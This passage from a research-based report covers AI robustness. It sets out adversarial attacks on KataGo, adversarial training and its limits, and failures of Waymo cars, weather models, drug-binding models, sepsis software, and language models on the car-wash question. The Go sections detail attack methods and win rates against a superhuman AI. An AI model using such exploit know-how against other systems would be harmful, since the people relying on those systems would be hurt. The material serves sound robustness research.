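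KataGo's average-case performance did not reveal the problem. Enthusiasts and professionals had trained with it for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness.

### Training on example positions

In December 2022, Wu began using positions with an encircling attack under way as the starting point for 0.08% of KataGo's training games, and later for a few tenths of a percent. This stopped the original attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against KataGo using only 32 visits.

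Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, soon trained two new attackers that could beat KataGo's strongest network from December 2023. One used a different form of the encircling attack and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The other used a new method they call the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker take two stones in a position where it needs to capture one stone back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves as illegal for this reason. The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but became much less effective above about 1,000.

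In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May, the encircling attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which got KataGo to make a bigger, longer ring. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Pelrine copied this attack by hand and beat the December 2023 network on his third attempt.

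### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method relied on someone to find each new type of position. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate this by training a defender against the latest attacker, then training the attacker against the improved defender, and repeating this for nine rounds. The defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. It became a little weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the version of KataGo it had started from, but it remained clearly superhuman.

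In each round, the defender learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training on, and it kept its resistance to earlier attackers. But one last attacker, trained against the final defender, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

The researchers also trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The nine rounds therefore gave some protection, at least against an attacker with a small budget. The researchers can't say whether training the attacker longer would have overcome this protection, because an attacker's progress is hard to predict. The original attacker made little progress for a long time, then suddenly began to beat KataGo playing with a lot of search.

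All the attackers in the series used some form of encirclement. They differed in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. A person who knows how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat them all, but the defender had to learn each variation largely separately.

### A different kind of network

KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for larger groups. A ring is a plausible example, because a small part of it can look well connected when the whole ring is in danger.

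To test this idea, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional part with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. They trained the new program from scratch on games against itself. It won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it is superhuman at 65,536 visits.

The original attacker, which had never trained against the new program, won 2.5% of games when the program had 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The program also misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate for White correctly dropped to 1.7%.

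The weakness can therefore occur without a convolutional design. A much deeper transformer might still avoid it, though the failure on such a small board makes distance less likely to be the main difficulty. Tseng and colleagues also mention another team's hybrid of the two designs, which resisted encirclement better but not completely.

| Program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the program's |
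|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original encirclement | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original encirclement | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, example positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, example positions | New encirclement | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more example positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
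| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted encirclement | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute figures include training any earlier attacker that the new one was based on. The last figure is so high because the transformer program had received very little training. Adapting the existing attacker to it took about 73% as much compute as training the program.

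The defences made KataGo harder to beat. The undefended version lost most of its games even when it searched with 10 million visits, and the defended versions did better with far less search. But none of the defended versions came close to what Tseng and colleagues call human robustness, which means there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently get a much better result. In the encircling games, an amateur who took over from KataGo at the right moment could capture the group inside the ring.

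Over the nine rounds, training the attackers to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders to stop known ones. This suggests that a faster way of finding attacks might help the defence most, because it would give the defenders more varied examples to train on.

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger, stronger networks that the KataGo project began releasing that month, so their results don't show whether current versions of KataGo have the weakness.

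### Is self-play to blame?

Since convolution has been ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining one. A program that only plays itself always faces an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots. If neither side can attack a ring, building one doesn't lead to losses, and the training games contain little to correct the mistake. Some idealised forms of self-play provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but practical training has no such guarantee.

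The transformer program's one loss to a professional fits this explanation. Its opponent chose the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening that early versions of KataGo had also played badly. Wu had corrected the fault by adding positions from that opening to KataGo's training games. The transformer program trained without them and seems to have developed a similar weakness.

More self-play didn't fix the transformer program's vulnerability to the encircling attack either. The vulnerability appeared early in training and showed no sign of falling as the program became stronger. The same happened with a small convolutional network that the researchers trained for comparison.

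But a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation. KataGo and the nine-round defender trained on many games involving rings, and both still lost to new variations. Self-play may explain why the programs didn't initially learn about rings, but something about how neural networks generalise explains why they learned so narrowly from examples. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that deep learning in general is at fault.

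Simpler games show more directly that self-play can produce strong players with weaknesses, because a computer can work out the best move in any position. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained programs by self-play, using a method similar to KataGo's, to play Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing blocks of squares from a rectangle, and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses. Their Connect Four program chose a best move 78.5% of the time, but it made at least one mistake in each of 60 games, and the first usually came in the opening moves.

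When Kong and colleagues also trained the programs on the correct moves, the Chomp program played 60 perfect games on a 10-by-11 board. Yet it chose a best move in only 29 of 35 positions that the researchers reached by playing random moves on the same board. The sample is small, but it illustrates how a program can play perfectly in the positions it usually reaches and still make mistakes in others. An opponent like the one that beat KataGo wins by steering the game into those other positions.

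### Does the result apply beyond Go?

Go ought to be one of the easier domains in which to build a system that performs well in the worst case. KataGo is much further above human level than the image classifiers and language models discussed earlier. An attacker can only make legal moves, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can write anything. Go is also a contest, so programs already train against an opponent that is trying to win, and playing well never requires a program to leave itself open to attack. The defenders also knew which attack to prepare for, and it was simple enough to explain to a beginner. If these advantages were not enough to make Go programs robust, high average-case performance is unlikely to guarantee good worst-case performance in messier settings.

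The success of these attacks on Go programs is a reason to test other AI systems, not evidence that they have a comparable weakness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. One mistake about a large group can decide a game, whereas many other tasks allow a system to recover. The leading Go programs also have similar designs and training methods, so an attack that works on several of them is weaker evidence about AI in general than one that works on several dissimilar systems.

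The conditions also favoured the attacker, which played about a million training games against an opponent that never changed. A company running a commercial system could limit how many attempts each user makes, watch for suspicious patterns, and update the system after the first few losses. These measures would help less against someone who developed an attack on a public system and then used it on the commercial one, which Wang and colleagues consider possible.

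## What happens when conditions differ from the training data?

The program that beat KataGo found its weakness by playing about a million games against it. Outside board games, changing conditions can expose a system's weaknesses without an attacker. For example, a road may close, a hospital may admit a different mix of patients, or temperatures in a heatwave may exceed every earlier reading.

Conditions that differ from the training data have been a problem for driverless taxis, weather models, programs that predict how drugs bind to proteins, and hospital software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these, only the taxis are supported by good evidence that they outperform people. The weather models outperform older forecasting methods, and the protein programs often agree with laboratory measurements. The sepsis software is a useful comparison, but the evaluations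 below don't show that it is better than clinicians.

### What a held-out test measures

Developers usually set aside part of their data before training and test the finished system on it. This held-out test can show whether the system has merely memorised its training examples. But both parts of the data come from the same places, years and equipment, so the test only measures how well the system does on data like its training data.

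If a kind of input never occurs in the source, it has no effect on the score, even if the system always gets it wrong. Rare inputs are nearly as easy to miss. Suppose a dangerous situation makes up one in 100,000 inputs and the test has 10,000. The chance that the test doesn't include it at all is

(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 90%

A larger test would help with rare situations, but not with those that the source doesn't contain.

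A held-out test can't distinguish between two rules that agree on all the data from the training source. For example, two models trained to predict electricity demand from temperature on days below 40 °C might learn different rules, one in which demand keeps rising with the heat and one in which it levels off at 40 °C. They would get the same score on every held-out day below 40 °C, and only a hotter day would show which is wrong. Similarly, a network that reads chest X-rays can do well in its home hospital by recognising which machine took the picture. To find such faults, testers need data from another place or period, or deliberately altered inputs.

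### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers. The distances that Waymo lists for five areas add up to about 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, which it puts at 55 fewer crashes. This implies that people would have had

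55 / 0.95 ≈ 58

such crashes, and that Waymo's cars had about three. For crashes in which an airbag went off, the company reports a reduction of 82%, or 357 crashes, which implies about 78 instead of 435.

Three serious crashes are too few to estimate the percentage precisely, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between three and 58. Waymo says an earlier study of 56.7 million miles found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company produced these figures itself, although it says a journal on traffic injuries accepted the earlier study. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

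The low crash rate also carried over to a new city. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 94% fewer airbag crashes and 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles. Atlanta has its own road layouts and traffic patterns, so this is evidence that the system can cope with some unfamiliar conditions. The mileage is too low to show much about the worst crashes. Human drivers would have averaged only about 1.2 serious or fatal crashes over that distance, with a 30% chance of having none.

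Waymo explained in an earlier version of its safety page that the human crash rates in these comparisons were for surface streets, so the comparisons don't show that its cars are safer on freeways. Crash rates also leave out dangerous or illegal driving that doesn't end in a crash.

### Passing stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and says similar incidents had probably happened before.

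Waymo traced the fault to an August 2025 software update that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. According to the company's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road.

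School buses are common, and this fault had not appeared before the update. The update changed how the software makes predictions, and the new method interfered with a rule that had been working. The incidents are therefore evidence of brittleness, but not necessarily of trouble with unfamiliar inputs. Repeating old tests after every update is the obvious way to catch such a fault, but testing an unfamiliar road situation requires new tests.

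Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and decided in December to issue a formal recall. It knew of no collisions related to the fault and 12 traffic citations, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles at two million miles a week. The share of stopped school buses that the cars passed would be a more relevant figure, but the filing doesn't give the number of buses they met.

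Cars continued to pass school buses after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan a message asking whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the worker wrongly answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

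Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. The car had done better than these drivers until it received the wrong answer. Still, a competent driver wouldn't need help to recognise a school bus with flashing lights in clear daylight. The car also relied on a person to resolve its uncertainty, so it acted on that person's mistake.

By November 2026, the Austin school district had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools another six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA opened an inquiry that month into whether the 2025 fix had been adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Before deciding on the 2025 recall, Waymo's safety board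 had looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the filing doesn't include that rate, so it is unclear whether Waymo's cars do so more often than people.

### A power cut across San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported in its account of a public hearing that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the one that caused the outage.

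Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections on the day of the December power cut. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. This had worked in smaller power cuts. In December, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some held up traffic while they waited.

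Suppose the remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour from cars and normally get 100. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 900 an hour, the backlog grows by 300 an hour. After two hours, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait an hour for an answer.

Each intersection may look just like one from an earlier, smaller power cut, but more cars need help at the same time. Testing one car at a time would not reveal this problem, even at thousands of dark intersections. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a company that handles each car independently.

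Calculating a success rate from Waymo's 7,000 crossings would require the number of attempts. At the hearing in March 2026, the company also declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had per car. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the power cut, and human drivers were stuck too, but they didn't have to wait for someone else's permission to cross at dark traffic lights.

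Waymo paused its service that evening. It later apologised, gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively, and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. Republic World's *California Examines Incidents of Stalled Waymo Robotaxis After San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that a California regulator looked into the stalled cars.

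### Closed freeway lanes

Like KataGo's problem with encirclement, Waymo's problem on freeways returned after each fix. In April 2026, Waymo reviewed six incidents in Phoenix in which its cars had driven past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explains that its software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

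Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless cars there an "imminent hazard", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then suspended its freeway service in other states.

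Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One was for closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on the remedy. The other was for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the company's whole driverless fleet.

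Better recognition would not fix every such fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an earlier recall of cars that might only slow down, instead of stopping, after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road.

Waymo reported no collisions in the closed lanes, so these incidents don't contradict its crash figures. A fleet can have fewer crashes than human drivers and still make mistakes that a careful driver would avoid. Waymo's cars are also more likely than human drivers to make the same mistake together, because they run the same software. If one person misreads a row of cones, the driver behind may read it correctly, but seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on a single day.

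### Record heat and the strongest storms

Physics-based weather models use equations to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. AI models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere usually develops into the next, and they now often beat physics-based models on average scores. But record-breaking weather is outside the range of earlier weather at that place, so AI models that score well on average may not predict it as well.

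Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models did (*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, first posted in 2025). Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of missing examples more directly by removing the strongest tropical cyclones from a model's training data and then testing the model on such storms. According to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), these studies exposed substantial shortcomings and raised the concern that AI models succeed only in conditions well represented in their training data.

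A storm can also be unusual in its path rather than its strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested Pangu-Weather, an early AI weather model, on storms from 2020 to 2024. The model predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models overall, but did worse than they did on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Pangu-Weather's developers had previously demonstrated its skill on two extreme typhoons, but those were extreme mainly in intensity, so success on them was little evidence that the model could predict an unusual path.

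Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* that many of the reported weaknesses come from unsuitable tests. Earlier studies compared deterministic forecasts, which give a single value for each place and time, but these values can mean different things.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that next Friday's high will be 38 °C and a 10% chance that it will be 44 °C, and the local record is 42 °C. Developers often train deterministic AI models to minimise the average squared error. The best single forecast by that standard is the mean:

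0.9 × 38 + 0.1 × 44 = 38.6 °C

An AI model that forecasts the average outcome will never forecast a record in this situation, even if it has learned the odds perfectly. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible outcome, so it will sometimes forecast 44 °C. If testers count how many records each model forecasts, the physics-based model will look better, even if the AI model has learned just as much about the weather.

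A probabilistic forecast avoids this problem by giving a range of outcomes with their probabilities. Researchers often score such forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), on which lower is better:

CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

Here y is the observed temperature, and X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecast. For a single-value forecast, X and X′ are always equal, so the score is the size of the error. In the example, a forecast of 38.6 °C scores 0.6 if the day is ordinary and 5.4 if it breaks the record, or 1.08 on average. A forecast that gives the correct odds scores 0.06 and 4.86, or 0.54 on average. It is better in both cases, and it gives people warning that a record is possible.

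Wessel and colleagues compared probabilistic AI models with the ensemble forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs a physics-based model many times to show the range of possible outcomes. The AI models predicted extreme heat over land clearly better, including record-breaking heat, in every region and at every forecast length the researchers considered. They also missed fewer records, and measurements from weather stations confirmed the results.

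*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* also found encouraging results for storms when it tested three probabilistic AI models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two models in operational use improved on the ECMWF ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the whole globe. However, the storms they forecast still had much the same range of intensities as those in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, even though developers had trained them further on a newer ECMWF dataset. They had learned the relationship between wind and pressure in the newer data, but had not fully learned its storm intensities.

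The results for heat are a success in conditions new to a place, but they don't refute the cyclone experiment. A temperature of 44 °C may be a record in one city and ordinary in another, so a model trained on data from the whole world can learn about such heat elsewhere. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues call this translocation in a later paper on Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024. They distinguish it from extrapolation, learning from weaker events to predict ones stronger than any in the training data. To test extrapolation, researchers would have to train a probabilistic model without the hottest days from anywhere in the world and then see how well it forecasts them.

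### Drug molecules that should no longer fit

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Co-folding models predict the protein's shape and the drug molecule's position together. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. On PoseBusters, a standard benchmark, it placed 80.5% of molecules close to their true positions, and 93.2% when the researchers specified the pocket, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*.

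"Close" here means a root-mean-square deviation of at most 2 ångströms:

RMSD = √(average squared distance between predicted and true atom positions)

An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a molecule are typically about 1.5 ångströms apart. The benchmark compares predictions with structures measured in a laboratory, so it doesn't show whether the model outperforms chemists. Some of the test structures may also be too similar to those in the training data.

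In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters and colleagues (2025) changed the amino acids that line a protein's binding pocket, or the chemical groups on a drug molecule, so that the two should no longer fit together. For example, a bulky amino acid can fill the space the drug needs, and a negatively charged one can repel a negatively charged drug.

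The models still tended to put the drug in its original position, even where it clearly clashed with the protein or their charges repelled each other. They sometimes moved it partly out of the pocket, so they did not ignore the changes completely. Keeping the original position resembles giving a memorised answer to a medical exam question after the options have changed. An altered pocket often has no measured structure to compare with, so this kind of test doesn't produce an accuracy figure comparable to the 80.5%.

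A co-folding model has to put the drug somewhere because it predicts a structure, not whether the drug and protein will bind. Some drugs also still bind after a mutation. These are fair defences of a prediction when the mutation is mild, but they don't justify a structure with overlapping atoms, because the model could have placed the drug further away or given the prediction a low confidence score.

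A held-out test would be unlikely to expose this weakness. Researchers mostly publish structures of drugs and proteins that bind, so both the training data and the held-out data contain few examples of a drug that doesn't fit. A model can score well by learning where drugs of a certain type usually bind, without learning what would prevent them from binding.

This matters when a researcher wants to know whether a mutation will make a virus resistant to a drug. A model that leaves the drug in its old position could wrongly suggest that the drug will still work. Researchers can test the model on a pocket that obviously can't hold the drug before they trust its answer on a less obvious mutation. No regulator recalls research models the way NHTSA recalls cars, so these checks are largely up to the models' users.

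### Sepsis warnings in different hospitals

Epic, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, also sells software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. A timely warning could save lives by allowing early treatment. The software works from patients' records during their stay, unlike the medical language models that researchers tested on exam questions.

Researchers often measure such software by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Wong and colleagues published the best-known independent test of Epic's first version in 2021. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs across independent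 tests of that version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is fairly good.

The first version of Epic's sepsis model used the same fixed weights at every hospital. Hospitals differ in their patients, treatment habits and data quality, as *Transforming sepsis management* points out, so a formula that works in one may not work in another. Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version combines many decision trees, uses a newer definition of sepsis and trains on local data. Local training addresses the problem by making the training data more like the patients the model will be used on.

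The second version seems considerably better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four large American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This range can't be compared exactly with the first version's, because the patients and definitions of sepsis varied between studies. Performance still differed greatly between institutions, and most of the software's many alerts were false.

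Software with a high AUC can still give many false warnings because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 2% of 10,000 patients develop sepsis, and the software detects 80% of those cases but wrongly flags 10% of the other patients. It gives 160 correct warnings and 980 false ones, so only 14% of its warnings are correct. In a hospital with the same number of patients, 5% of whom develop sepsis, it would give 400 correct warnings and 950 false ones, so 30% would be correct. The share of correct warnings can therefore double from one hospital to another even though the software tells patients apart equally well in both.

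The validation study recommends that each hospital test the software on its own patients, plan how staff will handle false alarms, and silence some alerts. Silencing alerts reduces the burden on staff but can hide a correct warning, so a hospital would need to check which patients it affects.

None of these results shows that either version recognises sepsis better or earlier than clinicians do. Some studies judge the software by the highest risk score a patient receives during a stay, which may come after doctors have begun treatment. The second version also uses records of medication and laboratory results, so its score may rise partly because doctors suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics. To show an advantage over clinicians, a study would have to compare when each warning came with when staff first suspected sepsis, and count the cases that the software and the staff each missed.

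## Why do strong models miss an unstated fact in an everyday question?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Accounts differ on who came up with the question, perhaps because Anuradha Weeraman asked one of the same form about a repair shop, as Metz reports.

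This question depends on an unstated constraint that most people would not think to mention. Nothing in the question is unfamiliar, as a closed freeway or a record heatwave would be, and nobody has altered it to confuse a machine.

### How many models said "walk"?

Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models, put the question to 53 of them. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 42 said "walk" on a single run. When Opper asked each model ten more times, five always said "drive", 15 sometimes did and 33 never did. Ten runs can't establish that a model is fully reliable, since a model that answers correctly 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

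Some of the right answers came from bad reasoning. On the first run, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them would supposedly pollute more than a 50-metre drive. It gave the same argument in all ten later runs but recommended walking.

Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, put the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better over ten runs. Some people probably made the same mistake as the models, because random clicking could explain all of the human errors only if 57% of the participants had clicked at random.

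### Distance against the need for the car

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly a model leans towards each answer. They added the word "Final:" after the question and calculated the probability that the model's next word would be "walk" or "drive". Their score is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities:

score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

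A score of zero means the answers are equally likely. A score of +2.2 means odds of about 9 to 1 for walking, because *e*^2.2 ≈ 9, and a score of −2.2 means the same odds for driving. The method requires exact probabilities, so Li and colleagues used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models leaned towards walking in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from +2.2 to +13.8, and the highest means odds of nearly a million to one for walking. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose average of −2.4 means odds of 11 to 1 for driving. Li and colleagues also asked about filling up at a nearby petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a nearby shop. Across all three errands, the six models that failed the car-wash question got 9 of 108 prompts right. The tyre question is a poor test, though,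 because driving on a flat tyre can ruin the wheel.

Li and colleagues then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. For coffee, a sensible model's score would start above zero and fall below it as the walk got longer. For the car wash, a model that applied the constraint would score below zero at every distance, because the car has to be there. They expected such a model's scores to form a flat line on a graph.

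None of the models did. Each model's car-wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as its coffee scores (correlations between 0.80 and 0.97), but were lower by a roughly constant amount. At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash. The need for the car reduced the odds of walking by a factor of about 33, from roughly 4,400:1 to 130:1, so the model still strongly favoured walking.

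| Model | Average score, car wash at 100 m | Shortest tested distance at which it favoured driving: car wash / coffee | Average difference between car-wash and coffee scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.8 | 1 km / 10 km | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | 200 m / 1 km | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.0 | 500 m / 3 km | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.9 | 2 km / 5 km | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.2 | 1 km / 3 km | −2.4 |
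| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 | 3 km / never | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.4 | 10 m / 500 m | −2.5 |

GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but Li and colleagues don't think it used the constraint differently from the other models. Its preference for walking was already weak, at +0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift produced the right answer. The size of the shift supports their interpretation better than the slope of the line does, because someone who knows that the car must be there might still feel surer about driving when the car wash is 10 kilometres away.

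These scores describe a model's immediate answer, before it has written any reasoning. That answer can be odd, as when GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to the coffee shop even at 100 kilometres. In Wunderlich's test, which required a written reason, GPT-OSS-120B recommended driving to the car wash in only one of ten runs. The sweep is therefore good evidence that distance strongly influences the answer, but it can't show what a model will say after working through the question.

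Li and colleagues also masked parts of the question, replacing the goal or the distance with a blank, a vaguer phrase or one with the opposite implication, such as "buy a coffee" or "100km away". For the car wash, changing the distance moved every model towards driving. Changing the goal usually had a smaller effect, and not always in the same direction. The size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement, so they treat the result as only a rough indication.

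### When the constraint no longer applies

A model that always recommends driving would get the car-wash question right without considering where the car needs to be. Testers can detect this by asking a second question in which the car doesn't need to be at the car wash, such as whether to walk or drive there to buy a gift card. A model that considers whether the car is needed should change its answer.

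Li and colleagues built 100 such pairs, covering many everyday situations, and tried them on ten models. The two versions differ by a few words at most. In one pair, for example, they changed a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. They call the result selectivity:

selectivity = P(cautious choice when the constraint applies) − P(cautious choice when it doesn't)

The cautious choice, such as driving, is the one that respects the constraint. A model that always makes the cautious choice scores 100% on ordinary tests but has a selectivity of zero.

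There are five kinds of constraint. An object may have to be present, as the car must be at a car wash. The chosen means may be unable to do the job, as with carrying a sofa on foot. A plan may also fail because a precondition doesn't hold, the place doesn't offer the service, or a step or time limit prevents it.

| Model | Cautious choice when the constraint applies | Cautious choice when it doesn't | Cautious choice when an object has to be present |
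|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 28% |

Human raters made the cautious choice 96.5% of the time when the constraint applied and 9.8% when it didn't. Their selectivity was 0.867, higher than every model's except DeepSeek V4 Pro's, which was 0.876. The human figure is somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to discard questions on which people disagreed.

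Most of the models' errors were the opposite of the car-wash mistake, in that the models acted on a constraint that no longer applied. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but it made this opposite error in 18% of its answers to the altered questions. It would rank first on an ordinary test but ranks fourth on selectivity.

The models missed constraints mainly when an object had to be present. Pooled over all ten, they made the right choice 73% of the time on these questions and at least 92% of the time on every other kind. There were only 16 such questions, but 14 models showed the same weakness on a separate set of 500 prompts, averaging 61.5% when an object had to be present and 82% to 93% on the other kinds. As Li and colleagues weakened the misleading cue in matched questions from that set, for example by making the car wash two miles away instead of 50 metres, accuracy rose from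 70% to 84%.

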